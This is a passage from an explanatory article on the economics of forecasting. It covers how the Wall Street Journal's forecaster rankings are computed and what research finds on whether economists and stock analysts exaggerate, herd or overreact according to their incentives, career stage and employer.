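The table Ω has two parts. The first covers surprises nobody could have foreseen, which Eisenbeis and colleagues estimated by running 10,000 simulations of a statistical model of the economy. The second covers differences between forecasters, which they took from the spread of forecasts in the survey. The first part is laborious to compute but hardly needs updating, since rankings based on estimates five years apart had a correlation of 0.98.

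Finally, they converted d² into an accuracy score, the percentage of all possible forecasts that would have been further from the outcome. This step assumes that errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero.

This method greatly changed several places in the Journal's ranking of the July 1999 forecasts. The sums in the table come from applying the Journal's rule to the forecasts that Eisenbeis and colleagues list.

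| Forecaster | Sum of percentage errors | Journal's rank | Accuracy score | Rank by accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fosler | 25% | 1 | 99.6% | 1 |
| Sinai | 30% | 2 | 99.4% | 2 |
| Ramirez | 39% | 3 | 52.3% | 19 |
| Orr | 46% | 5 | 12.7% | 44 |
| Reynolds | 71% | 20 | 80.3% | 5 |
| Thayer | 94% | 37 | 79.1% | 6 |

(The paper's text puts Orr sixth in the Journal's ranking, but its table says fifth, and the sums agree with the table.)

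Much of the reshuffling comes from the exchange rate. By the paper's estimates, a one-standard-deviation error was 1.4 percentage points for growth and about 12 yen for the exchange rate. The Journal's rule would have counted these as errors of 38% and 12%, so a typical growth error counted more than three times as much as a typical exchange-rate error.

This helped Ramirez and Orr, whose worst forecasts were for the yen. Orr expected 135 yen to the dollar, but the actual rate was 102. His other five forecasts were very close, and the Journal's rule added only 32 points for the yen. His yen error was 2.8 standard deviations, or 7.8 when squared, while a typical forecast would have a d² of about 6 for all six variables together. Ramirez was 23 yen too high and also overestimated the 30-year bond yield by half a point.

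Reynolds had the opposite experience. He forecast growth of 2.57% when it was 3.7%, and unemployment of 4.7% when it was 4.1%. The correlation between errors in these two variables was −0.34, so an underestimate of one and an overestimate of the other were likely to occur together. Taken by themselves, the two errors contribute 1.2 to d². If he had overestimated both by the same amounts, they would have contributed 2.4.

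Eisenbeis and colleagues attribute Reynolds's rise mainly to this correlation, but judging by their own figures, the variances seem to explain much of the rise. With every correlation set to zero, Reynolds would have a d² of 3.2, still well ahead of Ramirez at 4.1 and Orr at 7.8.

Thayer underestimated growth and both interest rates and overestimated unemployment. The new method penalizes these errors less because they are all consistent with expecting a weaker economy than actually occurred. A reader who wants a coherent account of the economy may therefore prefer Thayer to a forecaster who got individual numbers right by luck, but someone who only buys bonds would not. Thayer forecast a bond yield of 5.2%, against an actual 6.48%, which was the worst of the nine bond forecasts that the paper lists.

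The accuracy score has a clear advantage over any ranking because it can be low for everyone. In January 2001 the forecasters largely agreed with one another and were all wrong, but a ranking would still have had a winner. *Forecast Evaluation with Cross-Sectional Data* later used the same method on the *Blue Chip* survey, which publishes many forecasts but had no overall measure of who did best.

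### How the Journal has ranked forecasters since

The Journal later developed scoring methods with the Atlanta Fed and used them in its ranking for 2012, which covered unemployment, growth and two measures of inflation, according to Big Think's *Why Do Economic Forecasters Still Have Jobs?* Eisenbeis was the bank's director of research in 2002, so the methods may well be based on his paper, although Big Think doesn't give the formula.

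That arrangement didn't last. The Journal ranked the forecasts for 2014, then published no ranking until it returned with a different method for 2017. Its article *The Most Accurate Economic Forecaster of 2017* (2018) explains the new rule. The Journal took the forecasts that 67 forecasters had made in January 2017 for five indicators:

- the federal funds rate, which the Federal Reserve controls, at the end of the year
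- unemployment in December
- growth over the year to the fourth quarter
- consumer price inflation over the same period
- the same inflation measure without food and energy

The Journal ranked the forecasters on each indicator by percentage error, then averaged each forecaster's five ranks. Macroeconomic Advisers, a forecasting firm in St. Louis, had the lowest average. The firm correctly predicted three interest rate increases and missed each of the other four figures by 0.2 percentage points. Its co-founder Chris Varvares credited modelling, judgement and "a good dosage of luck".

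Averaging ranks removes the old problem with small numbers, because all the errors on an indicator have the same divisor, and dividing by it can't change anyone's rank unless the actual value is zero. But the new rule rewards forecasters twice for getting inflation right, since two of the five indicators are nearly the same measure of it. An error's size also matters only insofar as it changes the forecaster's rank. If 30 forecasters are within 0.2 points of the actual unemployment rate, someone who misses by 0.3 points is at best 31st, while a forecaster who is wildly wrong about interest rates can't rank lower than 67th. A very bold forecast on one indicator can therefore worsen a forecaster's rank on that indicator by at most 66 places, and their average rank by about 13.

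The Journal suspended the ranking during the Covid pandemic because the economy was so volatile, Belinda Román, an economist at St. Mary's University in Texas, told the San Antonio Report. When it resumed for 2023, Román won against about 70 others. Her growth forecast of 2.8% was the closest to the reported 3.1%, so nobody else predicted a figure between 2.8% and 3.4%. In the terms of Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest, the outcome fell where she had few rivals. She didn't follow a formula for boldness, however, and told Miller, in *Economically sound*, that she looked at historical trends as well as models, including the extra jobs that come with holidays and local festivals.

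In its latest ranking on record, for 2024, the Journal congratulated five forecasters whose January forecasts came closest on four indicators combined. One was Lawrence Yun of the National Association of Realtors, which posted the announcement on its website. In early January 2026, Investopedia's *These Economists Nailed Their 2025 Forecast* (2026) independently checked the panel's forecasts for 2025 and singled out a team led by Joseph Davis at the investment firm Vanguard. That check was provisional because the official growth figure for the end of the year was not yet out.

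### The October 2026 survey

In the latest survey, 71 economists answered between 2 and 7 October 2026. Long-term interest rates had risen sharply over the summer, and the panel revised its forecasts to match. Ζαφειροπούλου (2026), in *WSJ*, an article on the Greek site Sofokleousin, gives the average forecasts for the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds:

| Date | July 2026 survey | October 2026 survey |
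|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| Middle of 2027 | 4.3% | 4.96% |
| End of 2027 | 4.26% | 4.78% |

The economists expected yields to fall only slowly. In the Journal's article, which the Swiss magazine Bilanz published in German as *Höhere US-Zinsen belasten Wirtschaft bis Ende 2027* (2026), they said the higher yields would persist even after inflation eased. The Congressional Budget Office had predicted in February that the ten-year yield would stay at or below 4.3% for the rest of the decade.

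A revision of 0.7 points in three months shows how much forecasts depend on public information that reaches all the economists at once. They still disagreed considerably. For December 2027, James Smith gave the lowest forecast, 3.95%, and Allen Sinai, who had come second in the July 1999 ranking, gave the highest, 5.63%. Both were more than 0.8 points from the average.

### Part contest, part reputation

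The rankings make the survey a contest by rewarding forecasters for beating one another, and the economists answer within a few days without seeing their rivals' current answers. The theory assumes a winner-take-all contest, but in the survey a high rank below first also brings some recognition. The Journal named four top forecasters for 2017 and five for 2024, and firms advertise places below first. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that exaggeration weakens when rewards decline gradually with rank.

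The contest is also intermittent, whereas a forecaster's reputation is at stake in every survey. Only the January forecasts counted toward the rankings for 2017 and 2024, so forecasters had nothing to win in the other surveys of those years. The panel that answered in January 2017 had seen no ranking for 2015 and had little reason to expect one for 2017. If competition for first place drives exaggeration, forecasts should be bolder in January than in other months, and bolder in periods when the Journal ranks forecasters regularly.

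The survey puts economists' reputations at stake because the Journal prints their names and employers. Clients and employers can compare any economist's forecasts with the outcomes, as the reputation theory requires. Many panel members have long records. Sinai, for example, answered 31 of the surveys between January 1986 and January 2002. Outsiders can also publicise failures that the Journal does not, and fear of such publicity would encourage caution. Big Think named the forecaster who came last for 2011 and two others with especially poor results over two years.

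A bold forecast can also get an economist's name into print, much as the Rolodex hypothesis suggests, more than a year before anyone knows whether it was right. *Wall Street Expectations for Treasury Yields* (Chinn 2026), a post on the blog Econbrowser about the October 2026 forecasts, gives the numbers of only two forecasters, Smith and Sinai, who were at the two extremes. They were forecasting the ten-year yield, which was not among the five indicators in the 2017 ranking, so a bold forecast of it might never help an economist win.

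## Whether published forecasts show too much caution or too much boldness

Smith and Sinai made the most extreme forecasts of the ten-year yield in October 2026, but they may have believed them. Since outsiders can't see a forecaster's private information, researchers look for a pattern in the errors of many forecasts.

### The slope of the errors

The orthogonality test can distinguish exaggeration, in which errors rise with the forecasts, from shading, in which they fall. The strength of the pattern also measures the distortion. Write F for the weight that a forecaster actually puts on the private signal, and H for the honest weight, τ/(τ + ν). A researcher who plots forecast errors against forecasts and fits a straight line should find a slope of

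1 − H/F.

Honest forecasts give a slope of zero. In the example with a common prior of 2% and equal precisions, contest forecasts give a slope of 0.19, so a forecast one point above the prior is on average 0.19 points too high. Shaded forecasts give a slope of −1, so a forecast one point above the prior is on average one point too low.

Ottaviani and Sørensen report that most studies have found a positive slope, as one would expect from a contest. This counts against both versions of their reputation theory, because shading produces a negative slope and the messages "high" and "low" produce none.

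### Why the simple test can mislead

If a recession surprises every forecaster, a survey of 40 economists will contain 40 errors with the same cause. Diebold, Mora and Shin's estimates for growth one quarter ahead imply that 40 forecasts provide only about as much information on the average error as 1.2 independent ones. Keane and Runkle argued that earlier studies had ignored this correlation between forecasters' errors, and that the bias those studies found might not be statistically significant.

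Researchers also don't observe the common prior, which changes over time. If public news points to 2% growth one year and 4% the next, all forecasts will follow it, honest or not, and this shared movement can hide a distortion. If the common prior in the example varied from year to year with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the slope for contest forecasts would fall from 0.19 to 0.08, even though forecasters exaggerated as much as before.

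### Evidence from stock analysts

Analysts' forecasts of company earnings make both problems easier to handle. Analysts publish at different times, so each can see the existing consensus, which researchers can use in place of the unseen prior. There are also far more companies reporting earnings than annual growth figures.

Zitzewitz (2001), in *Measuring Herding and Exaggeration by Equity Analysts and Other Opinion Sellers*, estimated how much analysts exaggerate their differences with the consensus. In the model's terms, this exaggeration is F/H, the published forecast's distance from the prior divided by the honest forecast's distance. The average was about 2.4. At that average, an analyst who predicted earnings 12 cents above the consensus had grounds to predict only about 5 cents above it.

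A factor of 2.4 would turn the honest 3% in the example into 4.4%, which is above even the raw signal of 4%. Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest can produce a factor that large only if private signals are less than about a sixth as precise as public information.

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, designed a test that counts how often forecasts miss on each side and ignores the size of the errors. Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann (2012), in *Housing Starts in Canada, Japan, and the United States*, explain that the test measures the share of forecasts above the consensus that turned out too high and the share of those below it that turned out too low. The test statistic, S, is the average of the two shares. It should be 0.5 if forecasters are honest, lower if they stay too close to the consensus, and higher if they move too far from it.

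Averaging the two shares removes the effect of common shocks. Suppose an unexpected recession causes 80% of the forecasts above the consensus to be too high, but only 20% of those below it to be too low. The average is still 50%. General optimism cancels in the same way. A few very large errors have little influence because each error counts once, regardless of its size.

With the common prior as the consensus, the forecasting rules in the example would give these results:

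| What forecasters report | Weight on the signal | Slope of error on forecast | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaded forecast | 0.25 | −1.00 | 0.35 |
| Honest forecast | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Contest forecast | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Raw signal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts' forecasts stray too far from the consensus, a pattern called anti-herding. Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2009) applied the same test to German analysts in *Do German security analysts herd?* and reached the same conclusion. Pierdzioch and colleagues studied more than 20,000 forecasts of housing starts from 1989 to 2009 and found anti-herding in all three countries covered. In Canada and the United States, forecasts were less accurate when anti-herding was stronger.

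The test is less reliable for surveys like the one on housing starts, in which everyone answers at the same time. If the consensus is the average of that survey, it reflects other people's signals, which the forecaster hadn't seen. A forecaster above the average probably received a signal that was too high by chance. In a very large panel with the example's numbers, S would be 0.75 for honest forecasters and 0.60 for forecasters who shade, so both would appear to anti-herd. Pierdzioch and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasters may not have known the consensus. Using the previous month's average would avoid the problem.

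### Signs of herding among analysts

Other research suggests that stock analysts are cautious and stay close to the consensus. Emory Business' *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (2011) describes a study by Jegadeesh and Kim of stock recommendations for 5,714 firms between 1993 and 2005. Share prices moved more when an analyst's new recommendation was a move away from the consensus than when it was a move toward it. Jegadeesh and Kim concluded that analysts herd and that investors, knowing this, pay more attention when an analyst breaks with the others.

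That evidence is indirect, because a recommendation that moves toward the consensus may simply give investors less new information. Recommendations are also coarser than earnings forecasts. An analyst choosing among a few grades, such as "buy" and "hold", can't exaggerate slightly, as an analyst forecasting earnings can by shifting the estimate a few cents. The same analysts might therefore herd in their recommendations and exaggerate in their forecasts.

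A more direct challenge comes from *Do Financial Analysts Herd?*, which uses mergers between brokerage houses. After a merger, fewer analysts cover a given company. Under the study's theory, the remaining forecasts should spread out if analysts want to be near one another, and bunch together if they want to be different. The study found strong evidence that analysts had an incentive to herd.

The merger study's result could still be consistent with Zitzewitz's factor of 2.4. The study tests what analysts gain from forecasting close to their colleagues, while the factor measures the forecasts they publish. Overconfident analysts might exaggerate heavily even if a wish to conform held them back a little.

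Cohn and Juergens (2014), in *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?*, separated analysts' influence on one another from the effect of news that reached them all. When a new forecast exceeded a colleague's latest one, the colleague raised hers by 0.21 to 0.36 cents for each cent of difference. Honest analysts would also adjust their forecasts toward a colleague's, because they learn from one another. Cohn and Juergens found no support for the idea that career concerns cause herding or anti-herding.

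### Weighing reputation against the contest

Economic forecasters may care about reputation and first place at once. Marinovic and colleagues put both into one model and estimated it from *Business Week*'s growth forecasts. Their forecaster maximises

(reputation payoff)^δ × (contest payoff)^(1 − δ).

The two payoffs are those of the separate reputation and contest theories. The ratio θ = δ/(1 − δ) measures how much reputation counts relative to the contest. In equilibrium, the weight on the private signal is

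α = {√[τ² + 4ντ − 8θν²/(τ + ν)] − τ}/(2ν).

When θ is zero, this is the pure contest weight. As θ rises, the weight falls, and it equals the honest weight at exactly one value:

θ = τν/[2(τ + ν)].

Forecasters exaggerate below that value and shade above it. An orthogonality test could therefore detect no distortion because two strong incentives cancel. The covariance between forecast and error also returns to zero as θ approaches τ(τ + ν)/(2ν), where forecasters ignore their signals.

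The *Business Week* data contain 1,318 forecasts for the years 1972 to 2004, from about 20 forecasters at the start and more than 60 at the end. Marinovic and colleagues estimated the three unknowns from three features of the data. The variance of growth gives 1/ν. The covariance of forecasts with growth, divided by the variance of growth, gives α. The variance of the forecasts, which equals α²(1/ν + 1/τ), then gives τ. (Their list of these relationships swaps the symbols τ and ν in two places, but their estimates use the right ones.)

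Forecasters gave their private information an estimated weight of 0.27, twice the 0.13 that honest forecasts would have given it. In a pure contest, the weight would have been about 0.32. By these estimates, forecasters' private information was poor, with noise about 6.5 times as variable as growth itself, and they exaggerated it substantially.

Marinovic and colleagues conclude that competition mostly drives the forecasts. Their estimate of δ is 0.0047, with a standard error of 0.0030, so they can't reject the possibility that reputation has no effect. But the small number understates reputation's importance in the model, because the reputation payoff uses squared percentage points and the contest payoff doesn't. With the estimated precisions, a θ of only 0.014 would be enough to make forecasters honest. The estimate is about a third of that, so reputation would offset a noticeable part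 of the exaggeration.

The finding that forecasters exaggerated comes from the same pattern as the orthogonality test. When one forecast was a point higher than another, growth averaged only about half a point higher. Marinovic and colleagues call the difference between 0.27 and 0.13 statistically significant, but their calculation treats the observations as independent. The 1,318 forecasts concern only 33 growth figures, so the uncertainty is probably much greater than they calculated.

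The separate estimates of α and τ are less trustworthy still, because the model keeps the common prior fixed for all 33 years. It therefore attributes year-to-year changes in forecasts to private signals, even when the forecasters were all responding to the same public news. As a result, it implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points among forecasts within a single year, while the actual average was 0.84. The model also predicts an average error of zero, but the forecasts averaged 2.7% and growth 3.2%. Some of that gap may come from later revisions to the official figures, which no forecaster could have seen.

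### Sincere forecasters who look strategic

Even a reliable finding that forecasters exaggerate wouldn't prove that they do so to win anything, because overconfident forecasters make the same errors. The *Business Week* estimates would also fit sincere forecasters who thought their information was about 2.4 times as precise as it was. Marinovic and colleagues accept that overconfidence could explain their results.

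Differences of opinion can have a similar effect. Suppose half the panel starts out believing that growth is usually 3% and the other half that it is usually 1%, when the true average is 2%. Each forecaster moves halfway from that belief toward their signal and reports the result sincerely. The optimists' forecasts will average 2.5% and the pessimists' 1.5%, so high forecasts tend to be too high and low ones too low. A regression of error on forecast has a slope of 0.33, steeper than in the contest.

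Forecasters seem to hold different starting beliefs or models. Marinovic and colleagues cite Patton and Timmermann's finding that forecasts differ most at long horizons, where private information is least useful. They say that different starting beliefs could have inflated their own estimate of exaggeration. If researchers knew who made each forecast, they could at least remove each person's usual optimism or pessimism, but the *Business Week* data don't identify the forecasters.

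Careless reporting could also create a positive slope by itself. If economists sometimes mistype a number or round it roughly, the slip raises or lowers the forecast and its error by the same amount.

Reputation could also cause exaggeration if forecasters know how good their information is. Accurate forecasters have reason to depart further from the common prior, so a forecaster might make a bold prediction to appear accurate. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that Zitzewitz proposed this explanation for analysts' behaviour. Marinovic and colleagues add that the effect is strongest when public information is precise, because departing from it then suggests that the forecaster has very good private information.

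### Whether forecasters overreact to news

Many surveys ask the same economists about the same future date more than once, so researchers can check whether the change in a forecast, called the revision, predicts the new forecast's error. An honest forecaster knows the revision when giving the new forecast, so it shouldn't predict the error. If upward revisions tend to leave forecasts too high, the forecaster overreacted to whatever caused the revision.

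In *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996) used forecast revisions to compare strategic and psychological explanations. According to Marinovic and colleagues' summary, forecasters who made large revisions also made large errors, so small revisions were a sign of skill. Forecasters who wanted to look skilled should have revised too little, but they revised too much, which cast doubt on the reputational explanation.

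Bordalo, Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer (2020) found overreaction in most of the forecast series they examined, which came mainly from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Gemmi and Valchev repeated their calculation and found that when an economist raised an inflation forecast by one point, the new forecast was on average 0.35 points too high. For growth forecasts, it was 0.10 points too high. Bordalo and colleagues explain the overreaction with diagnostic expectations, a theory in which people pay too much attention to whatever the latest news has made more likely.

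The consensus shows the opposite pattern. When the average growth forecast rose by one point, it was still about 0.65 points too low on average. The two patterns are compatible because averaging gives the common prior too much weight.

Clements (2022), in *Forecaster efficiency, accuracy and disagreement*, describes Fuhrer's objection to the claim that individual forecasters overreact. Fuhrer found that the level of a forecast, not its latest change, predicted the error, and concluded that forecasters smooth their forecasts and respond too little to news.

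### Public and private news

Overconfidence and a wish to stand out both lead forecasters to put too much weight on their private information. Diagnostic expectations should make them overreact to all news, both public and private. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have tried to measure the response to public news separately.

In *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, Broer and Kohlhas (2024) studied the Survey of Professional Forecasters and found that forecasters overreact to some kinds of public information and underreact to others. For example, inflation forecasters overreacted to the previous survey's consensus. Broer and Kohlhas argue that neither diagnostic expectations nor the main strategic theories can explain this mixture.

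One explanation is that forecasters overrate their own information and think it is better than other people's. The second belief affects how they read the consensus. Suppose the average forecast rises by half a point for each extra point of growth, but a forecaster who thinks the others are badly informed expects it to rise by only a quarter of a point. When it rises by half a point, she infers that growth will be two points higher instead of one. But she also gives this inference less weight because she thinks the consensus is unreliable. She will overreact or underreact to the consensus depending on which effect is stronger.

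Broer and Kohlhas found similar patterns in the euro area and among people who don't call themselves professional forecasters. This favours a psychological explanation, because people outside the profession have much less to gain from standing out.

Gemmi and Valchev reach a different conclusion from the same American survey. They argue that the surprise in a public signal is what matters, so they measure how far the previous consensus was from each economist's own previous forecast. Suppose two economists raise their growth forecasts by the same amount, but one started a point further below the consensus. On average, her new forecast will be 0.57 points further below the outcome than the other's. The consensus contained useful information that she didn't use.

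The same underreaction appeared in all 15 series, including inflation, unemployment and interest rates. In most of the series, forecasters overreacted to the rest of their information. Gemmi and Valchev say Broer and Kohlhas found mixed results because they used the level of the consensus without subtracting what each forecaster had previously expected.

Their results also seem less affected by careless reporting. When they removed outliers more strictly, the overall overreaction became much weaker, but the neglect of the consensus hardly changed.

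### Whether the motive is strategic

Gemmi and Valchev explain the neglect of public news by a desire to stand out. In their model, the forecaster minimises the expected value of

(f − x)² − λ(f − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the average forecast. A positive λ rewards distance from the average, and a negative one penalises it. If λ is 0.7, roughly the average of their estimates, the forecaster with a signal of 4% in the example publishes 3.54% instead of the honest 3%. The estimates ranged from 0.25 for business investment to 0.90 for state and local government spending. For growth, λ was 0.47, and the model implies that economists' true beliefs differed less than half as much as their published forecasts.

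These figures assume that the explanation is right, and the model accounts for only part of the pattern. Its forecasters neglect the consensus far less than real ones do, with an effect on growth forecasts of 0.13 in the model and 0.57 in the data. Gemmi and Valchev take this to mean that their estimates are conservative, but it could also mean that real forecasters neglect the consensus partly for reasons other than strategy.

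Gemmi and Valchev offer two further tests. The first uses the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts, which the Fed prepares for its policy meetings and publishes only after five years. The staff have little reason to stand out from private forecasters, and most of their forecasts showed no clear overreaction to their own information or underreaction to the consensus. Gemmi and Valchev name government spending as the only exception, but by their own estimates, the staff's consumer price forecasts also gave the consensus far too little weight, with an effect of 1.11 and a standard error of 0.39.

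The comparison supports the strategic explanation, but Fed and private forecasters differ in more than their incentives. Fed economists prepare their forecast together, and colleagues may correct one another's overconfidence. The comparison also includes only one Fed forecast per quarter, so the Fed estimates are less precise. For inflation measured by GDP prices, the Fed's estimated underreaction to the consensus was 0.39, with a standard error of 0.37, which is compatible with both zero and the 0.81 found among private forecasters.

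The second test compares how forecasters used two kinds of public news. They neglected the consensus more than the latest official figure for the variable they were predicting. A forecaster who wants to stand out would do this, because the consensus shows what rivals are predicting. But a forecaster who thinks rivals are badly informed would also trust the consensus less than an official figure. So the test is better evidence against general overreaction to news than against Broer and Kohlhas's kind of overconfidence.

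The dispute remains open. Gemmi and Valchev maintain in the version of their paper published in the *Journal of Monetary Economics* in 2026 that strategic incentives bias the surveys, while Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025) attribute the biases to overconfidence. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) presents strong evidence that forecasters misreport their expectations when payments reward them for it. This makes strategic reporting plausible but doesn't show how much of it occurs in economic surveys.

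In 2025, Hack, Pavlova and Rostam-Afschar designed an experiment to change only what forecasters know about their rivals, as described on the Social Science Prediction Platform. It uses a monthly survey of German financial experts by the research institute ZEW in Mannheim. A randomly chosen group of participants learns what share of the others had previously given a lower growth forecast than their own, and the researchers then check whether those in the group change their forecasts.

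If economists moved their forecasts toward those of their colleagues, the reason would be hard to identify, because an honest economist might also reconsider after learning that most colleagues disagreed. It would be much harder to explain a move in the opposite direction without a wish to stand out. An overconfident forecaster might ignore the other forecasts, but would have no obvious reason to move away from them.

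## How forecasts differ with career stage, employer and anonymity

Overconfident and strategic forecasters can make the same errors, but only strategic ones should change their forecasts when their incentives change. An economist who owns a consulting firm needs publicity more than one who advises a car maker's managers, and a newcomer has different concerns from a well-known veteran. To tell overconfidence from strategy, researchers have compared forecasts by economists at different career stages and with different employers, and forecasts from surveys that publish forecasters' names with those from anonymous surveys.

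### Theories about age and boldness

Ottaviani and Sørensen's main reputation model assumes that forecasters don't know how talented they are, but Trueman's *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior* (1994) studies stock analysts who do. Better forecasters have more precise signals, so their honest forecasts tend to be further from the common prior. In the example with a prior of 2%, honest forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.87 percentage points if the forecaster's signal is three times as precise as the prior, but only 0.5 points if it is a third as precise. A weak forecaster who wants to pass for a strong one therefore has a reason to exaggerate. The same motive can also lead to caution. Trueman's analysts sometimes repeat what colleagues have already announced, even when their own information supports a different forecast.

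Theories differ on how these motives change over a career. In Prendergast and Stole's *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996), a manager wants to seem quick to learn. Early on, the manager overreacts to new information, because a fast learner would react strongly. Later, the manager reacts too little, because changing course would suggest that the earlier decisions were wrong.

Avery and Chevalier predict the reverse in *Herding over the Career* (1999). In their model, young managers don't yet know how able they are and copy others, as they do in Scharfstein and Stein's. Older managers have learned how able they are, and those confident in their ability go against the crowd to show it.

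The treatment of stock analysts fits Avery and Chevalier's prediction better. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (2000), Hong, Kubik and Solomon found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts and after bold ones. The inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus. An advantage of this study is that the researchers observed both a penalty and the behaviour it should cause.

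### Whether economists grow bolder with experience

Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, looked for a similar pattern among economists who gave forecasts to *Business Week* from 1971 to 1992. The data covered 118 economists and 15 econometric models, according to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996). Lamont argued that if forecasters cared only about accuracy, their distance from the consensus shouldn't depend on their age. But growth forecasts moved 0.22 percentage points further from the consensus for every ten years of experience and became less accurate.

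The loss of accuracy counts against the explanation that more experienced economists stray further from the consensus because they have better information and honestly give it more weight. If that were the reason, their forecasts would become more accurate with experience.

Self-employment, rather than age, probably explains why older forecasters were bolder and less accurate. Economists who stayed with one employer changed little, while 11 people who founded consulting firms under their own names became much bolder. "When you own your own firm, you just want publicity more," Lamont told The University of Chicago Magazine. Mitchell and Pearce add that the decline in accuracy with age disappeared once Lamont allowed for the behaviour of self-employed forecasters.

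The 11 founders are useful evidence because the same people's forecasts changed when their rewards did, whereas a comparison of different people can't separate the effect of a job from the kind of person who takes it. But the group is small, and some founders may have left their employers because they had come to disagree with everyone else.

Studies of other surveys have not confirmed the age effect. Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated the test and got results that contradict Lamont's. Stark argues that a difference in method between the two surveys can reconcile the findings. One obvious difference is that the Survey of Professional Forecasters is anonymous, and a bold forecast wins no publicity if readers can't tell who made it. Batchelor (2007), in *Forecaster Behaviour and Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*,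 cites two more studies that found no age effect. Pons-Novell studied the Livingston Survey, which is also anonymous, and Ashiya and Doi studied economists in Japan.

Anonymity can't be the whole explanation, because *The Wall Street Journal* prints names and its panel doesn't show the effect either. Mitchell and Pearce studied 93 economists who made at least six forecasts for the Journal between 1982 and 2002. They tested whether a forecast's distance from the average of the others depended on the economist's time on the panel, the type of employer, and how much the panel disagreed. Experience made forecasts slightly less bold. After ten years, an economist's interest rate forecasts were about 0.04 percentage points closer to the average than a newcomer's, and exchange-rate forecasts were a little less than one yen closer.

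In *Evaluating the Rationality of the Forecasts of The Wall Street Journal's Panel*, Houck ran a smaller test on the same survey, following the five economists with the longest records in each of five forecast series. Economists moved significantly further from the consensus over time in only two of the 25 cases, and chance alone could produce that many.

Changes in panel membership complicate all these comparisons. Mitchell and Pearce point out that economists with extreme and inaccurate forecasts may drop out to avoid bad publicity. The veterans who remain would then look cautious even if none of them had changed.

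Clements (2021), in *Do survey joiners and leavers differ from regular participants?*, studied the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1991 to 2014 and found that economists who were about to leave the survey made less accurate growth forecasts than those who stayed. Newcomers were worse than regulars at estimating the probabilities of different inflation rates. Clements suggests that they may need time to learn this unusual task, so experience can affect skill as well as incentives.

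Distance from the consensus is also a poor test of Prendergast and Stole's theory, which predicts that veterans cling to their own earlier decisions. If news moves everyone else's forecast from 2% to 4%, a veteran who stays at 2% will look bold by this measure.

### Which employers tolerate bold forecasts

Forecasters' incentives differ more clearly by employer than by age. Laster and colleagues expected manufacturers, which use forecasts mainly for internal planning, to care most about accuracy, and independent consultants to care most about publicity. They expected banks, securities firms and econometric modelling firms to fall in between. Their publicity model therefore predicted that independents would make the boldest forecasts and manufacturers the most cautious.

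They tested this with 1,197 December forecasts of the following year's growth, which 129 firms gave to *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. The forecasts covered 1977 to 1996. The table shows how far, on average, each group's forecasts were from the consensus. The last column gives Mitchell and Pearce's estimates for bond yields in the Journal's survey, measured against a mixed group that includes universities and professional associations.

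| Employer | *Blue Chip*: average distance from the consensus for growth | Journal: extra distance from the average for bond yields |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial corporations | 0.37 points | −0.10 points |
| Banks | 0.41 | −0.09 |
| Econometric modellers | 0.43 | −0.10 |
| Other employers | 0.45 | 0 (basis for comparison) |
| Securities firms | 0.52 | +0.01 |
| Independent forecasters | 0.82 | +0.07, or +0.13 if the firm bears the forecaster's name |

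Independent forecasters' predictions were about twice as far from the *Blue Chip* consensus as those of banks and corporations. The pattern changed little when Laster and colleagues adjusted for years in which everyone disagreed more than usual. The type of employer explained only 10% of the variation in distance from the consensus, so most of the variation was among forecasters with the same type of employer or from one year to the next.

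A lack of resources doesn't easily explain why independents were so bold, because a small firm with poor information should stay close to the consensus if it forecasts honestly. Independents also had the largest errors, which suggests that their boldness didn't come from better information. Overconfidence could still explain it, since people who are unusually sure of their own views may be more likely to set up on their own.

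In the Journal's survey, the clearest contrast is between banks and firms named after the forecaster. Economists whose firms carried their names made interest rate forecasts 0.13 to 0.22 points further from the average, depending on the rate and the sample. This is substantial, because the standard deviation of the panel's bond forecasts in the 1990s was usually about 0.4 points. Their exchange rate forecasts were about 1.7 yen further from the average. Independent forecasters whose firms did not carry their names were only slightly bolder than the comparison group, and the difference was statistically significant only for bonds.

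Laster and colleagues had expected forecasters to emphasize accuracy more when predicting bond yields and exchange rates, because clients use those predictions to invest. Mitchell and Pearce's results show that the employer affects even these forecasts.

Mitchell and Pearce conclude that forecasters whose firms bear their names make extreme forecasts because they gain most from being right when others are wrong. But when Mitchell and Pearce allowed for each economist's own tendency toward boldness, the employer effects were no longer statistically significant. Economists only occasionally moved between types of employer, so the data can't easily show whether consulting firms make economists bold or attract bold economists. Lamont's 11 founders are better evidence on that question.

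### How well the Journal's economists forecast

Mitchell and Pearce also tested whether individual economists' forecasts were biased, meaning too high or too low on average. They studied six-month forecasts of the Treasury bill rate, the Treasury bond yield and the yen-dollar exchange rate by the 33 economists who had answered at least twenty surveys. Unlike growth figures, these numbers are never revised, so it is clear what the economists were trying to predict.

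Interest rates and exchange rates tend to wander without returning to a fixed level, which can make ordinary regressions misleading. The first test therefore checked whether each economist's forecasts wandered in the same way as the actual figures while the forecast errors did not. Of the 99 sets of forecasts, 67 passed. Such tests can miss real biases in short records, so Mitchell and Pearce also checked whether each economist's average error differed from zero at the 10% significance level. They found bias in 9 of the 33 sets of bill forecasts, 11 sets of bond forecasts and 4 sets of exchange-rate forecasts. Of the 33 economists, 19 showed no significant bias on this test for any of the three variables.

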